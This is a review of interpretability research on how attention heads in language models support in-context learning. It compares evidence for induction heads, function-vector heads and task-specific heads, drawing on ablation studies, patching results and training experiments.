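Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small models that have attention layers but no FFNs. In the two-layer model they analysed, the only substantial interaction between layers linked one previous-token head to several induction heads. One-layer models had cruder copying heads, which can repeat a token from the context but can't take into account what preceded it. Induction therefore seemed to explain most of what the second layer added.

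Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads could account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models didn't form induction heads and showed little of this rise.

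The changes in individual predictions also looked like induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley".

This evidence is correlational, and something else could have caused both changes. For example, models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative for large models, which have room for more kinds of combination. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one, so the shared timing of the changes is weaker evidence in the large models.

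To test the connection more directly, they changed the architecture so that one layer was enough for induction. Each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job for it. One-layer models now showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. The experiment is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the jump, but it covered only one- and two-layer models. A large model could still rely on other mechanisms too.

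The strongest causal evidence comes from ablations in the small models. Olsson and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time while holding the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In models without FFNs, almost all of the token-loss difference appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with FFNs, induction heads clearly contributed, but the researchers considered the evidence that these heads were the main mechanism only suggestive. They had no ablations for their larger models.

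The token-loss difference makes these ablations harder to interpret, because removing most other heads *increased* it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that removing those heads damaged ordinary prediction, leaving more for context to contribute.

This evidence also does not directly extend to few-shot tasks. On the ducks prompt, a strict induction head at the last arrow would promote "bark" and "roar", the tokens that followed the earlier arrows, instead of "quack". Induction heads can explain performance on tasks like this only if they match by meaning or supply information that other components transform.

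Some heads do seem to match more loosely. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the random-token test and also performed more abstract tasks. One attended to the next word to translate in an English, French or German version of the same sentence. Another was tested on lists in which each line paired a month or colour with an animal or fruit, then gave a number for the type of pair. At the colon before the number, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same type of pair. These examples make a general role plausible, but Olsson and colleagues selected them by hand and didn't remove the heads to see whether translation or classification got worse.

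### Induction heads in OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues looked for the same heads in a much larger model, OPT-66B, and scored all 4,608 of its heads on 100 random sequences of varying length. Only a small set had high prefix-matching scores, while considerably more had high copying scores.

They then checked whether these heads were also important for the 14 tasks. They added up the prefix-matching scores of all heads and called the total the model's capacity for prefix matching. They removed heads in order of their aggregate gradient scores, least important first, and tracked how much of the total remained. Most of the capacity remained after they removed the first 20% of heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%. If importance had nothing to do with prefix matching, removing 20% of the heads would remove about 20% of the capacity. Copying capacity fell quickly and steadily from the start,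 so even unimportant heads do a fair amount of copying.

Heads that were important when the prompt contained examples had higher prefix-matching scores than heads that were important without examples, as the induction hypothesis predicts. The least important heads for HellaSwag and ReCoRD had little prefix-matching capacity, while those for OpenBookQA had more. This makes sense for ReCoRD, because the answer is a name that already appears in the passage.

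The two sets of heads overlap, but this doesn't show that induction makes the shared heads important. A head may do induction on random tokens and something different on a science question. Some overlap would also arise because the earliest layers contain few heads of either kind. Bansal and colleagues didn't run the test needed to establish a causal role, which is to remove the induction heads and compare the damage with that from removing other heads.

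The pruning results may count against a dominant role for induction, because the model seems able to lose much of its prefix-matching capacity with little effect on the tasks. That capacity starts to fall steeply after 40% of the heads are removed, yet average accuracy is only one or two points lower at 60%. However, the total capacity includes small scores from thousands of heads, so the few strongest induction heads may all have survived.

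### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing experiment on two newer models. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% and 3%, which is about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 and 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. They removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English sentences. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, so any difference in effect can't be due to the layers alone.

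The first tasks used abstract patterns that the models were unlikely to know from training. In one, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to tell fruit–animal pairs from furniture–profession pairs. The examples in this word-pair task never contained the query's words, so matching exact words wasn't enough. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

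| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Induction attention blocked in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 61.2 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 83.3 |

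Removing ten heads from Llama lowered its score on repeated letters by 31.6 points, about three-quarters of its margin over guessing. This drop is the study's headline figure of "up to ~32%", although removing 31 heads lowered the score further. InternLM2's scores fell less, especially on word pairs, where it still scored 89% without its 69 strongest induction heads. Either it has other ways to do the task, or prefix-matching scores do not identify some of the heads it uses.

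Crosbie and Shutova next tested language tasks such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none, and how much of that benefit the ablation removed. On SUBJ, a test of whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of Llama's heads eliminated 63.8% of the benefit, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%. On SST-2, a sentiment test, the loss was 113% of the benefit, so the model did worse with examples than without them. For nearly all tasks, the ablation did more damage with ten examples than with none; the exception in Llama was ETHOS, a hate-speech test. This suggests that the heads help the model use examples, not just process text.

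These percentages can be large when the original benefit is small, and they can also change because zero-shot accuracy changes. In InternLM2, removing a random 3% of heads reduced the benefit on WSC more than removing induction heads did, partly because the random ablation raised zero-shot accuracy. The results with arbitrary labels are easier to interpret. When "Foo" and "Bar" replaced "Yes" and "No", or "Positive" and "Negative", Llama did better than chance on only three of the tasks, and removing the highest-scoring 1% of its heads lowered performance on each by around 20%. Removing 3% did no further damage, so those first ten or so heads seem to be responsible.

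To test whether the heads' attention pattern mattered, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the letter tasks, the last colon could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons. This was usually somewhat less harmful than ablating the heads in Llama, but more harmful in InternLM2 (see table). Blocking may do more harm because attention weights must still add up to one, so a blocked head attends to the wrong tokens and adds misleading information, whereas an ablated head adds only its average output.

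The blocking experiment confirms that these heads need to read the labels in earlier examples. It doesn't show how they select the right one, because it blocks "Foo" and "Bar" alike. Every label follows a colon, so strict induction would promote both. The heads must also use information about which earlier examples resemble the query, and computing that information may be the harder part of the task.

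Other ablations also indicate that induction heads matter most when the task is close to copying. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continues a list in its original order. Removing 50 induction heads lowered the probability of recalling the next item from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing random heads lowered it to 0.90. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance.

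Attention heads don't do this alone, either. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested small models on copying after removing either the top induction head or the FFN in the same layer. Removing the FFN lowered the score about as much or more. In Pythia-70M, the score fell by 1.41 without the head and 2.16 without the FFN, although an FFN is a much larger component.

Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism behind few-shot learning. Random heads are also a weak comparison for determining which specialised heads matter most. Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of induction heads' effect on few-shot accuracy to those that are also function-vector heads, and Kapl and colleagues likewise found that removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did.

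### Training models on extra copying

If induction heads drive in-context learning, one might expect training that strengthens them to improve it. Bansal and colleagues suggested such training for future models, and Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried a version of it. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, either alone or with short copying exercises mixed in. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string again (forward copying), by the string in reverse (backward copying), or by either at random (a mixture). At the start of training, half the text samples had an exercise before them, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size used the same amount of training compute.

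The extra copying made little difference to scores on standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2, and the best of the others averaged 24.3. The natural-text model was clearly the best at that size on 19 simple tasks with ten examples each, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Since the models have only 12 to 24 heads per layer, 2% is less than one head. The study's scoring rule sets a minimum of one head per layer, so the ablation presumably removed the top-ranked head from every layer, including layers with no real induction head. The table gives the percentage change in the average score on the 19 tasks, with the change from removing random heads in brackets.

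| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With forward copying | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With backward copying | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With the mixture | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads in all twelve models, which supports a causal role. The damage was greatest in the natural-text models. Sabry and Belz conclude that extra copying produces more induction activity but spreads it over redundant heads, and that producing this activity does not necessarily make a model depend on it.

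The general point is sound, but the results support the specific conclusion less well. At 0.5 billion parameters, the natural-text model no longer shows the greatest dependence once we subtract the effect of random ablation. The difference is 10.4 points for natural text, 14.1 for forward copying and 12.5 for the mixture. At 0.13 billion, removing random heads improved the natural-text model by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise.

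The exercises did not increase induction activity at every model size. At 1 billion parameters, Sabry and Belz found 12 heads with positive induction scores among those they selected from the natural-text model, but only 6 among those from the forward-copying model. The natural-text model also did better on the 19 tasks and lost more performance when its induction heads were removed. This fits the induction hypothesis quite well. The two smaller sizes are clearer cases of more induction activity without better performance, since the exercises produced slightly more induction heads there, in earlier layers, but no consistent gain.

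The exercises also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 14.9 with any of the exercises and 14.1 without them. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the loss of natural training text may therefore have offset any benefit from better copying.

The number of induction heads can be a poor guide to a model's ability. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a dedicated component for copying. On one test with repeated random sequences, these models had 4 induction heads but copied better than ordinary models, which had 13 to 15. The dedicated component did work that ordinary models spread across many heads.

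## The case that the core consists of function-vector heads

Strict induction can't produce "quack" on the ducks prompt, because the model has to infer how each animal relates to the word after its arrow and apply the same relation to ducks. The rival proposal is that a few function-vector heads gather this relation from the examples and carry it to the end of the prompt as a single vector.

### How to find function-vector heads

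*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure. In an antonym task, for example, a prompt might be "hot → cold, tall → short, wet →", and the right answer is "dry".

We first collect many antonym prompts that the model completes correctly, and average each head's output at the last token. For head $h$, task $t$ and a set of prompts $P_t$, the average is

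$$\bar a_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p).$$

Each prompt ends with a different query, so averaging the head's output across prompts mostly cancels out information about specific words such as "wet" or "dry". The result is what the head adds on antonym prompts in general.

Next, we scramble the answers in the examples, which might give "hot → short, tall → cold, wet →". The words and the format stay the same, but the examples no longer show a consistent relation, so the model usually gives "dry" a lower probability. We then run the scrambled prompt again, replacing one head's output with its average from the good prompts. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

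$$S_h = f(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the scrambled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. If the probability of "dry" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06. As in other forms of patching, a head that only recognises the arrow format scores about zero.

Todd and colleagues average the scores over many prompts and tasks and select the highest-scoring heads, $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

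$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}.$$

To test the vector, they add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. If the prompt is just "good →" and the model answers "bad", the vector has made it produce an antonym without any examples in the prompt.

They selected 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, about 2% in each case. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six tasks: antonyms, capital cities, capitalisation, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

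| Model | Scrambled examples | Scrambled examples, vector added | No examples | No examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten good examples, so the vector alone recovers more than half of GPT-J's few-shot performance on these tasks and more than four-fifths of Llama 2's. On 34 further tasks, the figures without examples were 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

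The selected heads are the same for every task, and only their outputs differ. This explains how one set of heads could serve many tasks, so it makes the idea of a shared core more specific than the pruning of OPT-66B did.

A test by Todd and colleagues indicates that a function vector carries more than a list of likely answers. When they converted the vector for capitals directly into words, the top ones were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", which suggested that the vector might simply make all typical answers more likely. To test this, they constructed new vectors that favoured the same 100 top words to the same degree. Without examples, the new vectors reached 4.8% accuracy on antonyms, against 48.2% for the real function vector, and 58.1% on capitals, against 83.2%.

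A function vector's effect drops sharply when it is added in late layers, which suggests that later components have to act on it. Function-vector heads seem to specify the task without carrying it out, so even a complete list of them would leave out much of the computation.

Some function vectors can be combined by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, subtracted the vector for copying the first item, and added the vector for copying the last item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples of the task. The same arithmetic failed for French translation, where accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% with ten examples.

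Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result at the same time without examining individual heads. They ran a prompt with examples and an irrelevant query, and saved the whole residual stream at the final arrow token after a middle layer. They then ran the real query without examples, replacing the residual stream at its arrow token with the saved version. Across 18 tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80% to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy.

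The saved stream could override examples of another task. When the examples showed past tenses but the inserted stream came from prompts about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. So by the middle layers, the final arrow's stream contains most of the information the model needs about these tasks. The experiment doesn't identify the heads that put that information there.

### Removing function-vector heads and induction heads

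Adding a function vector can show that it triggers a task, but doesn't show that the model normally depends on the heads that produce it. Yin and Steinhardt tested for this dependence by ablating heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score, based on prefix matching, and a function-vector score, using Todd and colleagues' method. They classified the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively.

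In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20, so 5% is one shared head and 15% is three. Two randomly chosen groups of that size would share 0.4 heads on average. In Pythia-70M, which has 48 heads, each group is a single head, so the lack of overlap there is weak evidence that the groups are distinct.

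In most models, the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Unrelated heads would average the 50th percentile, so the two groups have a good deal in common, even though they are mostly different heads.

Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top 1% to 20% of heads, ranked by either function-vector score or induction score. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and the gap between induction and function-vector heads shrank as they removed more heads. But the two sets of removed heads also overlapped more as they grew. If a typical function-vector head is in the top 10% for induction, removing the top 10% of induction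 heads will also remove many function-vector heads.

To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, they used ablation with exclusion. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors and took the next one on the induction list instead. When removing function-vector heads, they likewise skipped the top 2% for induction. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage to few-shot accuracy as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, Pythia-70M.

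Yin and Steinhardt conclude that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that are both induction and function-vector heads. This explains the results of large ablations well, but those of small ones less well. In the seven models with no overlap, the top 2% of induction heads include no shared heads, so excluding shared heads can't change the result of removing that 2%. Crosbie and Shutova removed only the top 1% and 3%, so the explanation covers their results only if their newer models have more overlap or if a few shared heads caused most of the performance loss.

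The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score already measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends, so it isn't very surprising that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot answers. The comparison would be fairer if induction heads were also chosen by their causal effect, for example on copying.

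The experiment spares only the top 2% of heads for induction, so the function-vector heads it ablates can still include some in, say, the top 5%. Some of the heads whose ablation hurt performance may therefore also do some induction, and the experiment can't rule out that this is part of what makes them useful.

### Why the two measures of in-context learning disagree

The ranking of function-vector and induction heads reverses when the measure is the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect on this measure, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind made little more difference than removing random heads.

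Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference and ablated heads only in small models. They could have been right that induction heads account for much of the improvement from early to late tokens, even if other heads account for most few-shot accuracy in larger models.

A training experiment supports this explanation. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. They trained one normally, and for the other they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of all tokens. The second model was much worse at copying, with accuracy 66% lower than the ordinary model's on repeated random sequences.

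The token-loss difference rose suddenly during the ordinary model's training but worsened during the training of the model with weaker copying. Yet the two models did about equally well on 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a capital or translating a word. With five examples, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the other 19.5%. When Şahin and colleagues excluded examples that had the same answer as the query, the model with weaker copying did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

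So a model can get worse on the token-loss difference but keep its few-shot ability. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump. The jump seems to reflect how much of ordinary text is repetition.

### Testing the heads on new tasks

Yin and Steinhardt's ablation experiment bears on the question of a shared core mainly because they found the heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another. They randomly split 37 of the tasks that Todd and colleagues had used into 26 for scoring the heads and 11 for testing. They then added eight new test tasks, of which four were variations on the existing ones and four required the model to track which attribute went with which thing.

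Removing the heads found on the 26 tasks substantially lowered average accuracy on the other 19. If every task had its own heads, this should have done little more damage than removing random heads. At least some of the same heads must therefore matter for tasks in both sets.

In GPT-J, scoring heads on a single task finds mostly the same heads as averaging over many tasks. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, repeated the procedure of Todd and colleagues separately for antonyms, capitals and past tenses. The top ten heads for these tasks included seven, eight and seven, respectively, of the ten that Todd and colleagues had found by averaging over about 40 tasks. Two lists of ten chosen at random from GPT-J's 448 heads would share about 0.2 heads on average.

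The OPT-66B study lacked this kind of evidence because its agreement was in the top 30% of heads, whereas here it is in the top 2%. This narrower agreement also suggests a much smaller core.

However, the test tasks resemble the scoring tasks. English–French, English–German and English–Spanish translation count as three separate tasks, and capitalising a word and capitalising its first letter count as two. A random split can easily put one task in the scoring set and a very similar one in the test set. Nearly all the tasks also consist of short input–output pairs, so the heads may be general only across tasks of this kind.

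Averaging the scores also favours heads that help with many tasks over a head that is vital for just one. The method is good at finding a shared set if there is one, but it can't show that the shared set is all a task needs, because a task could also depend on several heads of its own.

### How the heads develop during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training, using eight snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising slowly until the end. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, that is roughly 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. These timings are approximate because there were only eight snapshots per model.

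Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Their early induction scores were comparable to those of dedicated induction heads, but fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

They offer two conjectures about this. One is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A model would learn the simple mechanism first, use it to learn the more complex one, and rely on it less once the better mechanism was available. This fits the order in which the heads appear and the small effect of removing induction heads from trained models. The conjecture doesn't explain why some function-vector heads have low induction scores throughout training.

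Their other conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. On this view, the heads keep doing induction, and their induction scores fall only because their attention serves several purposes. Yin and Steinhardt think the ablations are evidence against this, because removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still hurts few-shot accuracy. But a head outside the top 2% can still do some induction, so the objection is not decisive.

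Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads were strong. Function-vector heads therefore can't easily explain the first gains. Either induction heads produced those gains, as the stepping-stone conjecture suggests, or some other change at that time led to both the induction heads and the gains.

Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still develop. Şahin and colleagues came close to this by removing much of the incentive to learn copying. Only one of their model's 128 heads ever put more than 80% of its attention in the right place for induction, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered for tasks that require new answers, and few-shot ability on these tasks emerged at about the same time in both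 models.

This is evidence against the idea that function-vector heads need a strong induction stage first. Some prefix matching may still help them develop, since the altered model retained some. The main comparison also used just one training run of each kind, and with accuracies of around 20%, the result may not hold for more capable models.

How much a model relies on each kind of head also depends on how it gets its layers. Kapl and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that started shallow and grew by duplicating its middle layers. Most of its strong induction heads descended from heads that had already done induction when the model was shallow. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot performance more in this model than in an ordinary model of the same size, though function-vector heads remained important. The small role that Yin and Steinhardt found for induction heads may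 therefore result partly from how developers usually train transformers.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads became more important relative to induction heads as models grew, but their largest models have about 7 billion parameters, roughly a tenth as many as OPT-66B. Extending the trend to much larger models is a guess. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors work in Llama 2 70B, but their experiments don't show how much worse the model would do without the heads.

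In very small models, the vectors may specify less. When Adler and colleagues injected a vector for capitals into GPT-2 small, the model named a capital city on all 120 test queries, but the right one only once. The vector seems to have conveyed the type of answer without making the model connect it to the country in the query.

The heads in Llama 2 7B have very low function-vector scores, and the reason is unclear. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that differences in architecture may be responsible. They also propose that models whose heads are larger relative to total model size have stronger function-vector heads. Head size can't explain the difference from Pythia-6.9B, which has the same number of layers and heads and the same head size. Another possible cause is the amount of training, since Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion.

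Llama 2 seems to have function vectors despite its low scores, since adding the summed vector to scrambled prompts recovered most of the model's normal accuracy, as it did in every model except Pythia-2.8B. Perhaps Llama 2 spreads the information over more heads, so that restoring one has little effect but restoring all of them together has a large one. If so, its core would be larger and harder to define than GPT-J's.

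The tasks are a more serious limitation. Most have one-word answers, such as a plural, a translation or the first item in a list. A few are harder, such as answering multiple-choice questions or classifying news articles, but none requires several steps of reasoning or a long answer. Hendel and colleagues note the same limitation in their own tasks and suggest that one vector may not be enough for more complex ones. The evidence also comes mostly from prompts with examples, although *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the procedure to written instructions.

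### Choosing the heads by another method

If function-vector heads are a distinct part of the model, different search methods should find the same heads. Adler and colleagues tried a method that needs no scrambled prompts or patching. They estimated what each head normally adds at a colon in ordinary text, which they call its mean field. They then averaged the head's output at the final colon of a task's prompts, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", and subtracted the mean field. They took the heads with the largest differences as candidate function-vector heads. This takes one forward pass per prompt instead of a patched run for every head.

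In GPT-J, the new method found seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had identified for antonyms, five of the ten for capitals and four of the ten for past tenses. Function vectors from the two sets of heads performed within three percentage points of each other on each task. Vectors from ten random heads almost never worked.

In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model with 208 heads, the two methods had only two or three heads in common out of ten, though this is more than the 0.5 expected by chance. The table shows percentage accuracy without examples after Adler and colleagues added the summed outputs of each set of heads.

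| Task | Heads in both top tens | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by mean field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 2 | 57 | 79 |
| Capitals | 2–3 | 91 | 1 |
| Past tenses | 3 | 47 | 96 |
| Languages of countries | 2 | 27 | 40 |
| Currencies | 2–3 | 7 | 0 |
| French translation | 2 | 0 | 38 |

The patching method did far better on capitals and far worse on past tenses and translation, so neither method is better overall. Part of the difference may come from noise in the patching scores. Gemma gave the right antonym an average probability of 0.35 even with scrambled examples, which leaves less room for any head to improve it. Injecting each head's output at its own layer instead of adding a single sum raised accuracy by 13 points on average but changed the comparison between the methods on only one task.

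The two methods also differ in how much overlap they find between tasks. Patching selected much the same heads for all six tasks and ranked the same head first every time. The mean-field method selected heads in earlier layers, and its selection varied more from task to task. The earlier heads may gather task-specific information and pass it to a common group of later heads, in which case both methods would be finding parts of the same process. Adler and colleagues didn't remove either set, so it's unclear which one Gemma needs.

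The heads found by patching may not be uniform either, since *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers".

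## The case that different tasks depend on different heads

Averaging scores over many tasks, as Todd and colleagues did, tends to find the heads those tasks share. Two recent studies instead searched separately for each task or ability and found heads that mattered a lot for one task but had little effect on another, or even made the model worse at it.

### Learning which heads to overwrite

Park and Rhee (2025), in *Soft Injection of Task Embeddings Outperforms Prompt-Based In-Context Learning*, introduced a method called SITE, and Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, extended it with further tests. SITE starts from the same kind of averages as a function vector, here taken over 50 prompts with ten solved examples each. The researchers then give the model a prompt without examples, and blend each head's own output at the last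 token, $o_h$, with its average from the solved prompts, $t_h$:

$$o_h \leftarrow (1-\alpha_h)\,o_h + \alpha_h\,t_h.$$

A head works as usual when its weight $\alpha_h$ is 0, and the average replaces its output when the weight is 1. SITE learns all the weights together, whereas Todd and colleagues scored heads one at a time. Every weight starts at 0.5, and 400 steps of gradient descent adjust the weights to make the right answers more likely. The model's own parameters stay fixed, so for Llama-3.1-8B the training adjusts only 1,024 numbers per task.

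Between 80% and 90% of the weights end up close to 0 or 1, even though the training objective doesn't reward extreme values. The researchers can therefore count every head with a weight above 0.5 as selected, which is about half of the model's heads for each task.

Park and colleagues tested the selected heads on 57 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 9.9%. Overwriting the selected heads raised this to 88.9%, while overwriting all the other heads lowered it to 3.7%. An ordinary prompt with ten examples gave 76.7%.

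The two groups of heads clearly differ, but the unselected ones may still be important. As with function vectors, the averages contain very little about the current query. If a head brings the word "wet" to the end of an antonym prompt, overwriting the head's output removes the word the model has to work on. Training would then push that head's weight towards 0 because the task needs the head's normal output. This could explain why overwriting the unselected heads makes the model perform worse than it does with no examples. The selected heads are where task information is useful, and they may be only some of the heads the task needs.

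### Swapping heads between tasks

The main evidence for task-specific heads comes from a swap test. The researchers keep the averages $t_h$ for the task they are testing, but overwrite the heads selected for a different task. This changes where the information goes, but not the information itself. The table shows percentage accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Its own heads | Heads for a similar task | Heads for another task |
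|---|---|---|---|
| Translate English to French | 81.2 | 80.7 (English to German) | 34.0 (an unrelated task) |
| Pick the abstract concept from three words | 99.0 | 98.1 (the same, from five words) | 0.5 (pick the concrete object) |
| Give a word's last letter as a capital | 87.7 | 86.0 (the same, in lower case) | 0.0 (pick the first of five words) |
| Pick the alphabetically first of three words | 52.9 | 86.7 (the same, from five words) | 23.3 (pick the alphabetically last of five) |

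Heads selected for one task work well on similar tasks but often very badly on others, especially when the two tasks look alike but need opposite answers. For example, accuracy at picking the one adjective from a list of five words fell from 94.3% to 3.3% with the heads selected for picking the verb.

The pattern also holds in much larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, English-to-French translation scored 85.6% with its own heads, 86.2% with the heads for German, and 0% with the heads for identifying organisations in a text.

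Similarity of meaning between tasks doesn't fully predict which heads transfer, though. Llama-3.1-8B gave the first letter of a word in lower case with 100% accuracy using the heads selected for French translation. In Mixtral-8x7B, French translation scored 80.6% with the heads selected for capitalising a word, against 82.2% with its own. These tasks share little except that each turns a single word into another short output, so the selection of heads may depend partly on the form of the task.

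### Do the selected heads show how the model does the task?

The swap results are not strong evidence that different tasks use different heads, because SITE doesn't always select the heads a model normally uses. It can enable a model to do tasks that the model can't do from examples. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B picked the alphabetically first of five words 18.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With SITE it scored 90.5%. Llama can't normally be using the selected heads to learn this task from examples, because it doesn't learn the task that way.

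The choice of heads itself seems to influence which task the model performs. When the task was to pick the alphabetically last of three words, the heads selected for picking the first of five gave 1.0% accuracy. Guessing would give about 33%, and even the worst of the unrelated tasks' heads gave 22.4%. The model probably picked the first word instead, even though the averages came from prompts about picking the last.

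In another test that supports this explanation, Park and colleagues replaced every average with a random vector and trained only the weights. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 82.9%, compared with 90.0% with the real averages and 76.7% with ten examples in the prompt. The random vectors contain no information about the task, so the training must have put that information into the weights. Park and colleagues compare this to methods that adapt a model by adjusting a small number of its parameters.

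Swapping heads can therefore fail for a reason that has little to do with how the model normally works. Weights trained for picking verbs may themselves make the model pick verbs. The real averages do improve the results, so the model's own task information contributes, but the swap test can't measure how much.

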